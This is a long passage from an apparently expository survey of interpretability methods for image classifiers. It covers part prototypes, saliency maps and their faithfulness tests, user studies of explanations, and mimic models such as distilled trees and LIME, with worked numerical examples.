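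According to *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, people consider ProtoPNet interpretable because its decision rests only on the prototypes, which a simple linear layer combines. The explanation is part of the target model's own computation, so ProtoPNet can't explain an existing network, such as the one that mislabelled the barn.

*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) adapts part prototypes to existing networks. Many image networks end by averaging each feature, or channel, over the picture to get a list v, then multiplying v by a weight matrix A. EPIC inserts an invertible matrix U, which mixes the channels, and changes the weights to AU⁻¹. The class scores stay the same because AU⁻¹Uv = Av.

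EPIC chooses U to make the channels pure. A channel's purity is its value at the place where it responds most strongly, divided by the length of the vector of all channel values there. If two channels have values 3 and 4 there, the second has a purity of 4/5 = 0.8. Each channel's prototypes are the five training images that activate it most. With EPIC, ResNet-50 kept its accuracy of 80.8% on ImageNet, while InfoDisent, an earlier method that alters the classifier, lowered it to 67.8%. Any invertible U would preserve the output equally well, so the unchanged accuracy doesn't show that EPIC's parts describe the network better than another set would.

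*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) presents a third design, which learns its parts without class labels. It builds on a large pretrained vision network without changing that network's parameters. For each picture, DisParQ selects 16 parts from a dictionary of 1,024 and assigns every location to exactly one of them. It also records a code for how each part looks in that picture. A decoder must then reproduce the original network's summary of the picture from this description alone. A linear classifier reached 83.2% on ImageNet with the reproduced summary and 83.4% with the original. To explain a prediction, DisParQ deletes one part from the description and measures how far the class score falls.

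### When matched patches don't look alike

All of these methods measure similarity between lists of features. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) object that two patches can have similar lists without looking similar to a person. They show that specially crafted noise and JPEG compression artefacts, which a person comparing two birds would ignore, can distort ProtoPNet's comparisons.

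Turbé and colleagues list another problem, spatial misalignment, in which the highlighted patch doesn't contain the pixels the model used. This can happen because a cell in a 7-by-7 grid may draw on a much larger area than the square it occupies. Someone who sees a box around a bird's head may wrongly conclude that only the head mattered.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tries to remedy this by adding a second explanation that describes the learned prototypes. Other designers show about ten patches per prototype so that viewers can look for what the patches share.

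*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lets users repair prototypes that mix several things, such as a bird's head and its wing. The user sorts the patches into two groups, and the program copies the prototype and trains each copy on one group. The researchers tested this with 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets. Participants saw the ten prototypes that an algorithm had ranked as most inconsistent, and judged 92% of these inconsistent for birds, 86% for cars and 71% for pets. These figures are a poor guide to prototypes in general, because the algorithm had picked the worst ones. After the split, participants rated 80% to 88% of the results as more consistent.

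Agreement between users on how to sort the patches was 89% for birds but only 50% for pets, so there may be no single grouping that looks right to everyone.

Turbé and colleagues instead start from large pretrained networks that represent local detail well and train a small addition of about a million parameters. One of their training objectives rewards the model for assigning a patch to the same prototype after its colour or position changes.

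However, splitting or retraining prototypes changes the model being explained. If a network treats a head and a wing as the same thing, a faithful explanation has to show that, even if it looks confusing. Michalski and colleagues' model kept its accuracy on real birds after ten splits, but on a synthetic dataset accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. These remedies are therefore most useful to designers who can change the classifier, while someone auditing a finished one needs to see the mismatch.

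### What people can do with parts

Pardyl and colleagues tested whether 120 people could understand the parts a model has learned. They compared DisParQ with two other methods, PIP-Net and CFM, on photographs of birds, cars and various objects and animals. In each of 21 questions, participants saw patches illustrating one part and chose which of four regions in a new picture matched it, or "none of the above". They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 52% with CFM. Guessing would give at most 25%. On birds, the difference between DisParQ and PIP-Net was not significant.

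In another 21 questions, the same people rated how consistent each part looked. DisParQ received the highest ratings overall. On the most varied dataset, PartImageNet, all three methods were rated similarly low, but participants found the right region 69% of the time with DisParQ, compared with 53% and 49% with the other two. Consistency ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people can do.

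Finding the region where a model locates a part is easier than predicting the model's label. Borycki and colleagues tested label prediction with 60 people per dataset, each answering 20 questions. Participants saw explanations for the network's two highest-scoring labels and had to identify which one the network had predicted. With EPIC, they were right 57% of the time on ImageNet and 55% on birds, compared with 50% for guessing. Both results were significantly above chance, but the gain in user fidelity is small. For LucidPPN, a method that separates the colour of a part from its other features, Borycki and colleagues list 68% on birds.

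In a second study of the same size, participants saw a picture with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct:

| Dataset | Correct predictions recognised | Wrong predictions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64% | 45% |
| Birds | 61% | 29% |

On birds, participants accepted 71% of the wrong predictions and only 61% of the correct ones. They did little better with heatmaps, recognising 33% of the wrong predictions on birds. Borycki and colleagues report no results from people who saw no explanation, so it is unclear whether the explanations caused this misplaced trust. Participants may have assumed that the model was usually right, and most people can't check a bird's species themselves. But when the network chooses a wrong label, it does so because something in the picture matched, so a matching patch is easy to find for wrong labels too.

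### Marking the part of a training image that mattered

Prototypes show what a part resembles, but they don't show where the network learned to rely on it. Training feature attribution addresses this. Bacha and George start with an attribution score S(z, z′) between a training example z and a test example z′, for which they use the gradient cosine. They then ask how this score would change if each pixel of the training image x changed slightly:

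saliency = ∇ₓ S(z, z′)

The score is most sensitive to pixels with large values in the map. Because such maps are noisy, the researchers average them over 50 copies of the training image with random noise added. The map also depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, it highlights the person when the test image shows a person and the dog when the test image shows a dog.

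Bacha and George illustrate the idea with ridge regression, which fits a linear function while penalising large weights. The rule to learn is y = x₁ + x₂. All training examples except one have the form (x₁, 0), so only the last one, (0, c), carries information about the second feature. A ridge prediction is exactly a sum with one term for each feature k of each training example i:

f(x′) = Σ_i Σ_k y_i x_ik (Ax′)_k, where A = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

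X is the table of training inputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a test input (0, t), the prediction is tc²/(c² + λ), and all of it comes from the second feature of the last example. If the training inputs are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3), λ = 1 and the test input is (0, 2), then Ax′ is (0, 0.2) and the only nonzero term is 3 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.8.

In this case, knowing the example is enough to know the feature, because (0, 3) has only one nonzero feature. The split is more informative if the training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with labels 2 and 0, and λ = 2. Now Ax′ is (0, 0.5), and the prediction for (0, 2) is 1. The prediction comes entirely from the second feature of (1, 1), even though both of that input's features equal 1.

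Deep networks have no such exact sum. The gradient measures sensitivity to small changes in a pixel, not the pixel's contribution. Bacha and George therefore tested whether the highlighted pixels matter. They trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and took 1,000 pairs of a test image and an influential image from the remaining 10%. In each influential image they kept only the highest-scoring pixels, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network on the result for one more step. This step lowered the loss on the test image by 0.08 on average when they kept the top 20% of pixels, but raised it by 0.08 when they kept a random 20%. The advantage over random pixels was statistically clear for every share up to 60%.

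They call this retraining, but a single extra step, like the gradient cosine, doesn't establish what shaped the network during its original training.

A planted shortcut provides more direct evidence. Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of sheep photographs, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often labelled sheep as cows when it was missing. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, highlighted the sheep in one such test image, but it could not have revealed the cause of the error because the square was not in the image. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square.

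In a version with CIFAR-10 images, the researchers varied the share of dog photographs that carried a patch. As that share rose, a larger share of the strongest map pixels fell inside the patch. The researchers knew what to look for in both experiments, but if the method highlighted the sky in photographs of flagpoles, a person would still have to judge whether the network had learned a shortcut or a reasonable clue.

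## Pixels and saliency maps

A saliency map scores each pixel separately, so it doesn't require predefined regions and can in principle follow something as thin as the rod of a weathervane. But the viewer has to work out which object, texture or shadow the bright pixels belong to. Most methods compute the scores either from the network's gradients or by hiding parts of the picture and recording how the output changes.

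### Maps from gradients

Let f(x) be the network's score for the predicted class, before it converts its scores into probabilities. The plain gradient map is

φ(x) = ∇ₓ f(x)

Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the network computes them all.

A gradient describes only small changes, so it can be zero for pixels that matter. Suppose a picture has two pixels, with brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.4, and the model's score is their sum, capped at 1. The sum is 1.2, so dimming either pixel slightly leaves the score at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, even though making both pixels black would lower the score to 0.

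Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline picture u, often a black one, to the actual picture:

φ(x) = (x − u) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(u + α(x − u)) dα

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a number of steps. In the two-pixel example, both gradients are 1 until the sum reaches 1, five sixths of the way along the path, and 0 after that. The average is 5/6, so the pixels get 0.8 × 5/6 = 0.67 and 0.4 × 5/6 = 0.33. These add up to 1, the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's.

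The baseline can also hide important pixels. Any pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of zero, because x − u is zero there. With a black baseline, a black weathervane against a bright sky would score zero, however much the network's output depended on it.

Plain gradient maps also tend to be noisy, and a barely visible change to the picture can alter them. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trace this to curvature. For a one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), where w is a list of weights and H is a smooth function, they prove that moving from picture x to picture x′ changes the map by at most

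max|H″| ‖w‖² ‖x′ − x‖

H″ is the second derivative of H. A model whose slope changes quickly can therefore produce very different saliency maps for two nearly identical pictures with the same label.

Grad-CAM, the most common method in user studies, avoids pixel-level noise by working on a late layer of the network, usually the last convolutional one. In ResNet-50 this layer is a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 channels. Write A_j(p) for the value of channel j in cell p, y for the class score and N for the number of cells. Grad-CAM first computes one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted channels in each cell and sets negative totals to zero:

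α_j = (1/N) Σ_p ∂y/∂A_j(p)

L(p) = max(0, Σ_j α_j A_j(p))

Finally, Grad-CAM enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. Each of the 49 cells then covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the smooth map looks more detailed than it is.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that the averaging in the first formula assumes a channel matters equally everywhere. For example, if a channel on a four-cell grid has values 1, 0, 0, 1 and gradients 0.8, 0, 0, 0, its weight is the average gradient, 0.2. Grad-CAM therefore gives 0.2 to both the first and last cells, although small changes in the last cell would have no effect. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies values and gradients cell by cell, gives 0.8 to the first cell and 0 to the last. *SVD-Fusion CAM* keeps the main spatial pattern of the gradients and combines layers of different resolutions. Combining layers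 made the map's brightest point fall on the target more often, by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but only 1 point for the largest.

### Maps from random masks

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works without access to gradients. Where extremal perturbation searches for one best mask, RISE averages many random ones. It multiplies the picture by each mask m_i, records the class score f(x ⊙ m_i), and gives pixel p the score

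S(p) = Σ_i f(x ⊙ m_i) m_i(p) / (N × E[m])

Here N is the number of masks and E[m] is the average share of the picture that a mask keeps. Suppose a picture has four cells and the program tries four masks, each of which keeps two cells:

| Cells kept | Class score |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.2 |

The divisor is 4 × 1/2 = 2. Cell 1 is visible in the masks that scored 0.9 and 0.8, so it gets 1.7/2 = 0.85. Cell 2 gets (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, cell 3 gets (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45 and cell 4 gets (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. Each cell's score is the average result of the masks that leave it visible.

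These numbers do not measure the cells' contributions. A classifier that added 0.7 for cell 1, 0.2 for cell 2, 0.1 for cell 3 and nothing for cell 4 would produce exactly the scores in the table. RISE ranks that classifier's cells correctly but gives cell 4 a value of 0.15, because other cells were visible at the same time. The result also depends on which masks the program draws. If it had included the two missing pairs, this classifier would have scored 0.7 on cells 1 and 4 and 0.3 on cells 2 and 3, and cell 4's value would have risen to 0.33. Real pictures need thousands of masks to keep this sampling noise down, and the network has to process every masked picture.

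### Selecting pixels by Bayesian Teaching

Bayesian Teaching also produces this map. The explanation is now a mask, and the learner model is the network itself, which classifies the masked picture. With equal priors, the teacher's probability for each mask is the mask's class score divided by the sum of all four scores, 2.0. The masks in the table get 0.45, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10. The designer averages all four masks, weighted by these probabilities, instead of showing just one. Cell 1 gets 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85, and the other cells get 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15.

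Both methods compute the same sum of masks weighted by class scores, but RISE divides it by N × E[m] and Bayesian Teaching divides it by the total of the class scores. The two maps match exactly here only because both divisors happen to be 2. If every class score were half as large, the RISE map would halve and the Bayesian Teaching map would stay the same. Neither divisor varies from pixel to pixel, so with the same masks the two maps always agree up to scale, and they look identical once a program stretches them to the same range of colours. The stretched map doesn't show how confident the network is, so the map for a label with a probability of 0.001 can be as vivid as the map for one with 0.9.

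For the experiment behind their psychological theory, Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 smooth masks per picture. They sampled surfaces from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, on a 224-by-224 grid. A length scale of 22.4 pixels made nearby pixels take similar values. The surfaces averaged −100 and mostly ranged from −500 to 300. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) turned each value a into a number between 0 and 1, so most of each mask was close to 0, with a few soft-edged openings. The researchers multiplied the picture by each mask, recorded the probability that ResNet-50 gave to the chosen label, and averaged the masks with these probabilities as weights.

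Like superpixel scores, an averaged map does not show how parts of the picture work together. If it marks two poles, the network may need both, or either may be enough.

### Tests of faithfulness

For a photograph, researchers have no independent record of which pixels the network relied on, so they test maps indirectly.

The randomisation test works for maps as it does for similarity scores, except that researchers usually randomise the weights layer by layer, from the output backwards. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised the final classification layer, maps built only from the activations of an earlier layer barely changed. Other maps fail because they mostly trace the edges in the picture. Passing the test is weak evidence because it shows only that a map depends on the weights, and a map with all its scores reversed would depend on them just as much.

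Deletion and insertion curves test how a saliency map ranks pixels. For a deletion curve, a program removes the highest-scoring pixels first and plots the class score as more of the picture disappears. A faithful map should make the curve fall early, so a small area under it is good. For an insertion curve, the program starts with an empty picture and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good. With the additive classifier from the RISE example, deleting cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn lowers the score from 1 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The area under this deletion curve is 0.225, compared with 0.775 for the opposite order.

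The curves use only the order of the scores, so they don't reveal that RISE overstated cell 4. A concise map can also get a poor deletion curve. For example, if a map marks only one of two dogs in a photograph, the other dog may keep the network's score high after the marked pixels are deleted. Like the superpixel methods, the curves also rely on testing the network on images with unnatural holes. Some researchers therefore delete the pixels from the training images too and retrain the network, but the retrained network can learn from the shape of the holes.

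In a pointing game, a map passes if its highest point falls inside a box or outline people drew around the labelled object. Fong and colleagues used this test for their masks. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that a faithful map fails the test if the network relied on the surroundings, and that an unfaithful map can pass by marking the object when the network used something else. If a red square had been visible in Bacha and George's sheep photographs, a map that marked only the sheep would have passed but missed the shortcut.

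### What a score means

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, worked around the lack of ground truth by building tasks where they knew which inputs mattered. Logical gates such as AND, OR and XOR (true if exactly one input is true) determined the correct label, and some extra inputs never affected it. They trained small convolutional and transformer networks on 21 such datasets and mainly analysed the networks that reached 100% accuracy. They then compared 14 scoring methods, including integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and variants of SHAP.

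Every input that the label requires should score higher than every irrelevant one. Integrated gradients did best on this measure but still failed on 25% of the samples, and Grad-CAM failed on 49%. No method was reliable for any type of gate, and XOR was generally the hardest. For each method, the researchers had left negative scores alone, set them to zero or dropped the minus sign, depending on which worked best. A user with a new map would not know which to choose.

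They then hid every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant one and retrained the networks. The retrained networks' accuracy exceeded what the visible inputs could logically justify by 22 percentage points with integrated gradients and 52 with Grad-CAM. Allowing for educated guesses about the hidden inputs reduced these gaps to 14 and 21 points. The networks had evidently learned part of the answer from which inputs were hidden.

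Short strings of logical inputs are very different from photographs, and Grad-CAM was originally a tool for images. Schwenke and Atzmueller think that image tasks mostly resemble combinations of AND and OR, which could explain why saliency maps often highlight the right object. But their questions about the scores still apply to photographs. A pixel that scores zero may still be relevant, a score of 8 may not mean twice the importance of a 4, and a 5 on one picture may not be comparable to a 5 on another.

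A saliency map can also be ambiguous when nobody has specified which question it is meant to answer. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort these questions along two axes. The first is whether the question is pointwise ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The second is whether it concerns a single class or a group of classes, as in "Why dog?" A patch of fur may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat.

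Most faithfulness tests track the score of one class, so they cover only pointwise questions. For contrastive maps, Elisha and colleagues propose hiding the marked pixels in steps of 10% and recording how the gap between the two classes' probabilities changes. In the barn experiment, the choice between "flagpole" and "barn" was a contrastive question, but the saliency map was pointwise, so pixels that support both labels would be bright even though they don't help anyone choose between them.

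### How people read a map

According to the theory of Yang and colleagues, people compare the map on the screen with the one they would have drawn themselves. Write e for the displayed map, x for the picture and c for a label. The theory predicts the probability that a person expects the label c:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

The prior P(c | x) is how often people expect this label without an explanation. The likelihood is

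p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim)]

where sim is the cosine similarity between the displayed map and the average of the maps that people draw for label c. The number λ sets how quickly a mismatch counts against a label, and it is the theory's only free parameter. The exponential form comes from Shepard's law of generalization, a result in psychology about how responses to one stimulus carry over to similar ones.

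Suppose 80% of people expect "barn" for the running example and 20% expect "flagpole". The displayed map's similarity is 0.9 to the maps people draw for "flagpole" and 0.4 to those they draw for "barn". With λ = 4, seeing the map multiplies the odds of "flagpole" over "barn" by e² ≈ 7.4, and the predicted share who expect "flagpole" rises from 20% to 65%.

To test this, the researchers gave one group of 41 people the 89 pictures without maps and another group of 46 the same pictures with maps. A further 137 people outlined the important regions for one of the two labels. User fidelity changed as follows:

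| Network's label | Without map | With map | Theory's prediction with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| Correct | 86% | 83% | 84% |

Across pictures, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. Part of this must come from the prior, because the researchers measured it from people's unaided guesses on the same pictures. In a stricter test, adding the map term predicted answers to held-out pictures better than the prior alone. The full model also beat a version that compared maps by raw pixel differences, though by a smaller margin, and a version in which greater similarity didn't always count in a label's favour.

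The theory also explains how a faithful map can mislead. When the network gives the correct label for odd reasons, its map differs from any map a person would draw for that label, so people become less likely to predict it. Maps lowered user fidelity for 33 of the 89 pictures. Even with maps, people predicted the network's errors at a rate slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

In principle, a designer could use this theory as the learner model to select maps that people will read correctly, but for now that would require human drawings for every picture.

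### Which tasks benefit

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024; journal version 2025) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. Of the 47 studies that compared saliency maps with giving no explanation, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found that the maps made performance worse. These percentages overlap because one study can find different effects in different conditions. They don't measure how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

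Saliency maps helped most often when the task was about the classifier, especially when people had to find a bias or bug. Participants with maps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale, although they did not reject it entirely. Developers said in interviews that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a network was using.

Saliency maps rarely improved people's own classifications of pictures. People already recognise everyday objects, and marking the wrinkles in a face doesn't show how to estimate age from them. In studies of medical images and of sonar images of mines, even experts usually did no better with maps than with no explanation. The clearest exception was in teaching, where learners who saw maps as feedback while studying hard categories did better on a later test.

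Saliency maps mostly helped people judge the classifier when its prediction was wrong, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but they helped people judge the picture only when the prediction was right. A map of a wrong prediction directs attention to the evidence for the wrong label, and in one study this led physicians to diagnose disease in healthy patients.

Müller attributes many of the null effects to a mismatch between map and task. A map shows only where the evidence is, so it helps when people need to know the location. Maps can also hinder users, partly because users take a plausible map as a sign that the network is correct, and partly because reading maps takes time. Map quality mattered surprisingly little. People estimated ages from faces equally well with normal and distorted maps, which suggests that they got little from either.

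The largest test of this kind involved 1,150 participants. Fel ran it with Colin and other colleagues, and draws on it in a doctoral thesis. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, concludes that maps are sufficient to identify biases in simple settings but of little use in complex ones. Participants in all three experiments had to predict the network's label:

- One network relied on a bias in its training data. Maps helped people to predict its errors.
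- Another network accurately separated two very similar types of leaf. Maps helped people to learn which features it used.
- The third often confused two similar species of fox. Maps did not help, probably because they looked almost the same whether the network was right or wrong.

The researchers also showed some participants maps unrelated to the network, which a program had computed from the picture alone by marking whatever stood out. These participants predicted the network's label less accurately than people with no map. An uninformative map is therefore worse than none, because people act on it. It is also a poor control condition, because a real map that has no effect will still seem helpful when compared with one that lowers accuracy.

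As remedies, Fel considers training networks to use the evidence that people use, or adding information about what the network detects in the bright area of the map. Maps with this added information did better than ordinary maps in every study in Müller's review that tried them.

### Maps that people like

People's ratings, their task performance and mathematical tests can favour different saliency maps. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed each of 166 people maps from one of three methods and gave them tasks such as estimating the classifier's accuracy. The methods were Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network and produces maps that look like outlines. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Grad-CAM improved people's abilities the most, but guided backpropagation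 had the best mathematical scores. Some of these scores were related to people's understanding, though often in counterintuitive ways.

In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues reported a study that relied on ratings alone. They had trained some networks adversarially, on pictures altered to raise the loss, and had added a step to some of these that smooths the values in an early layer. Both changes affect the network itself, not just the way a program draws the map. The researchers then asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps for 20 pictures, half of them from CIFAR-10, on a scale from 1 to 5:

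| Network | Map gives sufficient information | Trust in the classification | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% |
| Adversarially trained and smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% |

In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of the students found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand. They placed more trust in the classifications of the adversarially trained networks, which made about twice as many errors on unaltered pictures as the ordinary network. The adversarially trained networks did better on deliberately altered CIFAR-10 pictures, classifying about 54% correctly, compared with 5% for the ordinary one. But the students saw neither figure, and nobody asked them to predict what any of the networks would do.

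## Mimic models

A saliency map shows which parts of an input a network used, but not how they led to a label. A mimic model is a complete rule, such as a decision tree or a weighted sum, for turning any input into an output. People read this simpler rule as a description of the target model, which is valid only if the two models' outputs match closely and for the same reasons.

### Fitting one model to another

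Mimic learning needs only the target model's outputs, so it also works on a classifier whose inner workings are secret. It takes four steps:

1. Collect inputs, such as the original training inputs, unlabelled data or artificial examples.
2. Run the target model on each input and store its output.
3. Train a simpler model to reproduce these outputs instead of the true labels.
4. Run both models on fresh inputs and measure how often they agree.

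The stored outputs are usually soft targets, which give the target model's probability for every class. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a picture with probabilities of 0.9 for "dog", 0.1 for "cat", 10⁻⁶ for "cow" and 10⁻⁹ for "car". The hard target would be just "dog". The soft targets also show that the network assigns a much higher probability to "cat" than to "car".

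Probabilities as small as the last two barely affect training. Some researchers therefore fit the mimic to the logits, the scores z that the network computes before it converts them into probabilities. Others divide the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before the conversion:

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

With T = 5, the four probabilities become 0.58, 0.37, 0.04 and 0.01, so all four now affect the training.

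The last step measures model fidelity. Many researchers report only accuracy, which gives a range for how often the mimic and the target model agree, but not the exact figure. If the target model is right on 95% of inputs and the mimic on 85%, they agree on between 80% and 90%.

### From TREPAN to boosted trees

In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm approximated a network with one hidden layer with a decision tree, using the network's hard labels. Breiman and Shang similarly replaced an ensemble of decision trees that vote with a single tree.

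Later work mostly aimed to make models smaller. In 2006, Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil used a large ensemble to label data for training a compact model. In 2014, Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks to match the logits of deep ones. A shallow network is not much easier to understand than a deep one, but these results suggested that a simpler model could reproduce much of a complex model's behaviour.

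Che, Purushotham and colleagues applied the idea to explanation in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (2015). Their data covered 398 patients with acute respiratory failure in intensive care at a children's hospital, 80 of whom died within 60 days. They trained networks to predict these deaths, then fitted boosted trees to the networks' soft outputs. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the remaining errors, and adds up their outputs.

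The table gives their results for one of the networks. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.729 |
| Boosted trees trained on the true outcomes | 0.723 |
| Boosted trees mimicking the network | 0.757 |
| Single tree trained on the true outcomes | 0.597 |
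| Single tree mimicking the network | 0.668 |

Scores varied by 0.06 to 0.08 between test runs, so the order of the top three is uncertain. A mimic that predicts better than its target is useful to a hospital, but it can't be a perfect copy, because two models that rank all patients identically have the same AUC. Che and colleagues did not directly measure how often the mimic and the network agreed.

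### Whether anyone can read a boosted-tree mimic

Each of these mimics had up to 100 trees, with up to eight leaves per tree. To work out one patient's score by hand, a doctor would have to answer up to three questions per tree and then add up as many as 100 numbers. Most of these numbers are corrections to earlier ones, so a single tree means little by itself.

Che and colleagues instead presented the most important tree and a ranking of features. For the mimic that predicted deaths best, the top four features had a combined importance of only 0.135, out of a total of 1 for all 109 features, so such a short list leaves out most of the model's behaviour.

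They acknowledge that boosted trees can be harder to interpret than a single tree, but their single-tree mimics predicted less well than their boosted-tree mimics. Liu and colleagues object that boosted trees lack transparency, because people need further summaries to understand them and these summaries can introduce bias. They instead fitted ordinary single trees to a network's logits, which made the trees about 1% to 5% more accurate than trees of the same depth trained directly on the labels.

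### Soft decision trees

An ordinary decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each step. This suits tables, but a single pixel says little about a picture. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, therefore used trees in which every decision draws on the whole picture. Each inner node i has a filter w_i, with one weight per pixel, and a constant b_i. A picture x takes the right-hand branch with probability

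p_i(x) = σ(β(x·w_i + b_i)), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ)

A larger β makes the decisions sharper. Each leaf holds a fixed list of label probabilities, and the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the path to it. If a picture goes right at the top node with probability 0.9 and then left with probability 0.8, it reaches the leaf at the end of that path with probability 0.72.

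The tree's output is the list at the most probable leaf. Averaging over all leaves would be slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then involve every filter in the tree.

Frosst and Hinton tested trees of depth 8 on pictures of handwritten digits:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.21% |
| Soft tree trained on the network's predictions and the true labels | 96.76% |
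| Soft tree trained on the true labels alone | at most 94.45% |

This kind of training, called distillation, closed about half the gap. Given their accuracies, the distilled tree and the network must agree on between 96.0% and 97.6% of the digits. On a dataset of capital-letter attributes, a distilled tree was only 81.0% accurate, compared with 95.9% for the ensemble of networks it imitated, so the two must disagree on at least 14.9% of the letters.

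To explain how the tree classified a digit, a person looks at the eight filters on the digit's path. In a smaller tree, one of the lowest filters distinguishes a 3 from an 8 using the two areas where extra strokes would close the 3. But each filter is a map of pixel weights, so the viewer must still work out what its bright areas mean, as with a saliency map.

### LIME, a mimic for one prediction

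A global mimic has to match its target everywhere. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a new mimic for each prediction and needs it to match only nearby. For a photograph x, the program works as follows:

1. It divides the photograph into superpixels and describes each altered version by a list z′ of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a superpixel is visible.
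2. It hides random sets of superpixels by painting them grey.
3. It runs the classifier on each altered picture z and stores the score f(z) for the label in question.
4. It gives each altered picture a weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how far the neighbourhood extends.
5. It fits a linear model g(z′) with at most K nonzero weights.

The program looks for the model g that minimises

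L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

L is the weighted error and Ω is a complexity penalty, here zero for up to K nonzero weights and infinite for more. Trying every set of K superpixels would take too long, so the program chooses K of them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

Take the five invented "flagpole" scores given earlier for the barn photograph and its three superpixels. Suppose that π halves with each hidden superpixel, K is 3 and the linear model includes a constant. The best fit is

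g = 0.19 + 0.41 × weathervane + 0.21 × sky − 0.23 × building

For the building alone, this gives −0.04 instead of 0.08. A weighted sum can't express that the sky's effect depends on the weathervane.

### Why people see regions or words

The mimic model that LIME fits is a list of weights, but LIME explains an image classification by showing the photograph's superpixels with positive weights and greying out the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues fit the mimic to the presence or absence of things that people recognise, because people can't interpret the classifier's own inputs, such as three colour values per pixel or the long lists of numbers that stand for words in a text classifier.

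In the barn example, the viewer would see the weathervane and the sky, but not that the weathervane has about twice the weight of the sky, that the building counts against the label, or that the fit is imperfect. Yang and colleagues treat the display as a second teaching problem. In the first, fitting the mimic model, the explanation is the set of weights and the target inference is the decision boundary near the photograph. In the second, the explanation is the set of visible regions. Even if the first problem is solved well, viewers may draw the wrong conclusion from the regions.

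Some behaviour can't appear in this medium. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular superpixels can't explain the label.

For text, LIME can show words and their weights in a bar chart. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The chart revealed a flaw that the high accuracy had hidden, since it gave high weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

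### How closely local mimics fit

If the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the input, no linear model may describe it faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered inputs and showing the result to the user. A common measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

where f̄ is the target model's average output on these inputs. A perfect mimic scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

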